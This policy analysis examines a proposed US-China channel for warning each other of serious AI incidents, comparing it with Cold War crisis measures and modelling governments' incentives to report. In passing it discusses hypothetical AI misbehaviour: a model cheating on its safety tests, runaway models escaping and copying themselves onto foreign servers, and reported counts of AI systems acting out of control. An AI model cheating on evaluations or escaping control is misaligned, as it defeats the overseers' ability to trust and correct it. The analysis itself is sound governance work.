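The two governments' statements differ slightly in wording. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and would meet "by" November, while the Chinese State Council wrote that they had agreed on establishing it and would meet "in" November. The White House also called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout the passage.

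These differences are small, but each government devoted only one sentence to the channel. The hotline memorandum of 1963 was also short, but the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it, and its annex specified the equipment, the route and who would pay.

### What happened in November

Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The same article reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve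 American leadership.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, and Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This was the main AI result he announced. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks at some length, and none of them mention the incident channel. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

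The leaders met in November as planned, but it is unclear whether officials held the AI dialogue as a separate session or decided anything about the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What is still undefined

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that each government should be able to warn the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. The Cold War measures specified most of these details from the start.

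**Practical questions about three arrangements**

| Question | Hotline | Incidents at Sea Agreement | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a message? | An emergency, as the sending leader sees it | A suspected violation by the other navy | A "serious" incident, with no published definition |
| Who handles it? | Trained operators and translators, who pass it to the leader | Naval attachés and naval staffs | No published answer |
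| Must the other side reply? | No | Not at once, but the annual review takes up unsettled cases | No published answer |
| How do the two sides keep it in order? | Regular test messages | A yearly meeting | No published answer |

The definition of a serious incident may be the hardest to settle. Huxiu's *What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, says the main dispute is over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. It adds that Beijing wants reciprocity and does not want one side to define the threshold alone. It also reports that CLTR, a British research group, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July. Some threshold is necessary because, if every case had required an alert, the operators would have handled about ten a day in July and could easily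 have overlooked a serious one.

China's foreign ministry gave no details of the dialogue either. On 8 October, a reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department responsible, which she did not name, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

### What the channel costs

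The channel is cheap to set up, since it needs a secure link and some trained people. Nothing published so far obliges either government to send a warning or answer one, and the channel does not limit what either country's companies may build. By the definitions used for the Cold War measures, such an agreement is about as shallow as the hotline.

Using the channel could be much riskier. A warning that the other side can act on has to include technical detail, such as what the model can do, how to recognise its activity, and perhaps how it escaped. A rival's engineers could learn from these details. Leaders using the hotline never had to share anything similar, since they could explain a fleet's movements without describing how its radar worked.

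The AI channel, as Bessent describes it, also depends on each government reporting its own failures. This differs greatly from the naval agreement, under which an American captain reported what a Soviet ship had done, preferably with film. Naval officers sometimes admitted fault at the annual review, but usually after the other side had accused them.

Public rivalry makes such admissions riskier. In the CNBC interview after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. A Chinese official who reported a failure in a Chinese model would give Washington evidence for that argument. American officials have a similar reason to hesitate, because Beijing could use a warning about an American model to argue that Washington cannot control its own companies.

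### A stolen model and an embarrassing failure

Whether a government would accept these costs depends on the incident. Consider two invented cases.

In one scenario, criminals steal the weights of an American company's most capable model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with them and enough computers can run it. The thieves use the model to attack banks and power companies in both countries, partly from rented servers in China. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal written before the September agreement, lists the theft of weights by non-state groups among the events that would require Washington to reach Chinese experts quickly.

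In the other case, a leading American company discovers that its newest model has been cheating on its safety tests. Nobody outside the company has been harmed. The fault comes from a training method that Chinese companies also use, so a warning would help them avoid the same mistake.

In the theft case, suppose the attacks will do 40 units of damage in the United States, or 20 if China shuts down the servers on its territory. There is also a 10 percent chance that Beijing mistakes the attacks on Chinese banks for a deliberate American operation and retaliates, doing 100 units of damage to the United States. An early explanation cuts that chance to 2 percent, which reduces the expected damage by 8. A warning that China acts on is therefore worth 20 + 8 = 28 to the United States. If admitting the theft does 5 units of harm, Washington still gains 23 by speaking up, so it does not need a threat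 of punishment to do so.

But the warning only helps if somebody in Beijing reads it and acts on it. If the chance of that is less than 5 ÷ 28, or about 18 percent, Washington does better to stay silent. Beijing also has little reason to keep experts on duty if it expects no warnings. This is a coordination game in which each government wants to do its part once it expects the other to. They could also settle into neither doing so, which would look much like the US–China defence lines on which calls went unanswered.

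The numbers are different for the embarrassing failure. Suppose that each government has one to report in every round, and that each report lowers the reporter's payoff by 8 and raises the other side's by 12.

**Whether to report a failure that harmed nobody outside the company**

| | China reports | China stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States reports** | 4, 4 | −8, 12 |
| **The United States stays silent** | 12, −8 | 0, 0 |

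The first number in each cell is the American result. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when each could have had 4.

Repetition could help, as it does in the tariff model and the harassment game. If each side can tell when the other has hidden something, it can withhold its own reports in return. At a discount factor of 0.95, three rounds of withholding are enough to make concealment unprofitable. But a failure inside a company's test laboratory may leave no trace outside it, unlike a ship cutting across another's bow, which has witnesses. With these payoffs, if the other government discovers fewer than about one hidden failure in ten, even a permanent end to reporting would not deter concealment.

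The line between the two cases is less clear than it looks from the numbers. Telling Beijing that the stolen weights of America's best model are on servers in China also tells Chinese intelligence where to find a copy. If Washington puts the harm from that at 40, it will stay silent even if it is certain that China would help. The same applies to a runaway model that has copied itself onto Chinese machines. Washington may also suspect that the thieves work for the Chinese state. According to Huxiu, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies on 8 September of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's. Distillation is very different from stealing weights, but the accusation gives an idea of how much trust there would be when Washington sent a warning.

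Governments have also kept quiet about accidents that threatened their neighbours. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for more than two days, until radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish plant. Downs cites nuclear accident notification as an example of a coordination problem. Chernobyl suggests that officials may not see it that way in the first hours, when they still hope nobody will find out.

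At most, then, we can expect governments to use a voluntary channel for dangers that they cannot contain alone and that are likely to become public anyway. Such a channel would still be worth having. But a long silence would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened or that both sides were hiding their failures.

### Who would know, and who would be responsible

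The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles and ships that their agreements covered, but private companies develop most advanced AI, so a government can pass on only what its companies tell it. An engineer who finds a fault has to persuade managers to report it, and the company then has to tell its own government before any message can go abroad. The company may see even the stolen model as an embarrassing failure, because the scandal would hurt the company while a warning would mostly benefit others. Domestic rules that make companies report quickly may therefore improve the channel more than any agreement between the two governments about the line itself.

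Attribution is also harder than it was at sea, where ships carried flags and hull numbers. Bessent's phrase about incidents involving a country's own models is hard to apply to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. If a gang in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer may know nothing about it. An American company that runs its model on its own servers can at least review its customers' activity. The two governments could therefore accept the same reporting duties but have very different amounts to report, and each could take the difference as a sign of bad faith.

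The technology also changes quickly. The rule that warships should stay well clear of one another made sense in 1972 and still does, because ships still need room to turn. But a threshold based on what today's best models can do might be out of date within months, so an annual review would be too slow. The two sides could instead base the threshold on harm done, which would stay useful for longer.

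Redden and Saunders found three conditions behind the 1972 naval agreement: fear of escalation, similar exposure, and a political relationship that both sides wanted to protect. The two countries' exposure looks more similar in AI than it did in the waters off China. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. With that lead, the American model would win about 55 percent of the time. Both countries have leading developers whose models could escape or be misused, and networks that an attacker could hit. If China is as exposed as the United States, it has less reason than it had at sea to see the danger as a useful source of pressure.

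Political relations are good enough for talks but could easily worsen. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes these curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the relationship. The meeting went ahead, as the September talks had after the distillation accusations. These were mild tests because neither government had a working channel to give up.

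The AI channel is part of the trade talks, which exposes it to a risk that the 1972 naval agreement did not have. Two navies ran that agreement, and they had their own reasons to meet. If a tariff dispute stops the trade consultations, the AI dialogue could stop with them, much as the maritime talks stopped in 2022 over Taiwan.

### A near miss that neither side has acknowledged

Fear of escalation is the hardest condition to judge. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to the hotline after a crisis that frightened them both. The United States and China have shared no such experience with AI, though there has been at least one alarming report.

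According to Huxiu, CNN reported on 18 September 2026 on an incident from that spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report, saw that it had no basis and stopped the operation. CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

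The New York talks opened two days after the CNN report. Huxiu's commentary suggests a connection but concedes that neither government has drawn one. The timing is weak evidence because the two presidents had agreed in May to hold the talks, and Reuters had reported on 4 September that they were coming. The CNN report may still have made the alert system easier to accept.

The channel also probably would not have helped. Until the senior analyst intervened, the Americans believed the intelligence about the ship and did not know there had been an AI incident. Better checking inside the US military prevented the boarding, and the US could have warned Beijing only afterwards. If the troops had gone aboard, quickly admitting that the intelligence was false might have calmed the Chinese response, much as Johnson's message about the *Liberty* may have done in 1967. But a military analyst's mistake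 in using a chatbot might not count as a serious incident involving one country's models, and the Pentagon might not have admitted it on a line set up by the Treasury.

### What would have to change

If an American lab lost control of a model tomorrow, Bessent could call He Lifeng, or the embassy in Beijing could deliver a note. The channel is marginal unless it does something these contacts cannot.

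The channel's most likely advantage is putting people who understand the problem in touch with each other. That can easily go wrong. In May 2024, American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. A trade minister's office would have similar trouble with an overnight message about a model's behaviour.

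A few signs would indicate that the channel had changed something. Both governments could name the offices that answer it and run practice alerts, as the hotline's operators did from the beginning. They could also publish examples of incidents that call for a warning and require their companies to report such incidents at home. The strongest evidence would be a warning that embarrassed the sender and led the other side to act. None of these things had been announced by early December, but two months is not long for such an arrangement. Even the hotline, with its equipment specified in advance, took longer to open.

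### Proposals for the design

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a narrow design, a dedicated line for urgent notifications between American officials and technically capable Chinese ones. Besides stolen weights, its examples are a malfunctioning autonomous system and a hijacked one that attacks infrastructure in several countries. These cases resemble the stolen model more than the embarrassing failure. That focus is sensible because both governments have a reason to talk in such cases. Xiao would likewise begin with misuse by non-state groups, where Chinese and American interests overlap most clearly.

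Godek and Elmgren, whose proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the line to be part of a standing dialogue modelled on the US–China maritime talks. Godek and Elmgren give it four functions:

1. Agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Share information regularly about risks, incidents and domestic rules.
3. Set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
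4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

Only the third of these is a hotline. Regular meetings would let officials learn whom to call and what the other side means by an incident, and the review would let a government ask why it had received no warning. The review is the closest thing in any of the proposals to the naval annual review, and it offers some remedy for hidden failures that later come to light. But meetings are also more exposed to political disputes, because a government protesting about Taiwan or tariffs can cancel one publicly, while few people would notice if it stopped answering a hotline.

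Brookings sets a modest goal of "understandings" that might come out of the dialogue. It would first settle who attends, then how the talks should treat open-source models, China's access to American models, and chip controls. R Street also favours talking, but opposes any binding agreement. Neither position would hinder warnings about a shared danger, which governments have reason to send without a legal duty. But a purely voluntary exchange would probably produce very little information about embarrassing failures.

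Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* focuses more on what happens inside each government. It argues that agencies must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response, and that without these abilities an endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". It admits that distrust and rivalry remain the deeper obstacles. Its warning about agencies applies especially to the United States, where many senior officials leave every four years. The Soviet and American navies, by contrast, had permanent staffs who remembered the previous year's complaints.

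Lonergan's view that Cold War confidence-building offers only some guidance for AI is strongest on this point about evidence. Most of the older measures dealt with things the other side could see, such as a ship's course or a missile launch, so a launch notice was easy to check. Neither government can check from outside whether the other has reported every serious failure in its laboratories. A channel could still be useful, but this limit favours a design that starts with incidents visible to both countries.

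### Stepping stone or substitute

Some supporters hope that a modest channel will lead to deeper limits on AI, such as a shared ceiling on what companies may build. Others worry that governments will cite the channel as proof that they have dealt with the problem, and go no further.

The Cold War record shows that modest risk-reduction measures can exist alongside more demanding limits on weapons, but it gives little sign that the measures led to those limits. The timing seems to favour the hopeful view, since the test ban followed the hotline by six weeks and the missile defence treaty came a day after the naval agreement. But negotiators had been working on these treaties separately, and it is hard to name anything in the test ban that depended on the hotline. The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, which most clearly grew out of the naval rules, was another risk-reduction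 measure rather than a limit on weapons.

Opponents of naval limits evidently believed that small measures would lead to larger ones. Vice Admiral Larson opposed even giving notice of exercises because he feared the precedent. He may have been wrong about where notice would lead, but a government that shares his fear has a reason to keep even a harmless measure vague. Similar caution could explain why Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails.

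Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that monitoring is usually the obstacle to limits, and a line for warnings does not help one government count the other's chips or inspect its data centres. The wider dialogue might do more to prepare for limits. If the two sides do compare methods of testing models before release, as Bessent said he expected, they could develop common measurements of what a model can do. A limit on dangerous capabilities would need such measurements and a way to verify that companies had tested their best models honestly.

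The channel could displace stronger measures only if governments would otherwise pursue them. At present there is little to displace, since Trump went to Shenzhen and spoke against global rules. The risk would be greater after a serious accident, when voters and legislators might demand limits and officials could answer that a channel already existed. If the government concerned had not used it, critics could cite that silence as evidence that voluntary warnings were not enough. A prompt warning that kept the damage small, however, might make stronger limits seem somewhat less urgent, even though a warning might not be able to contain the next accident.
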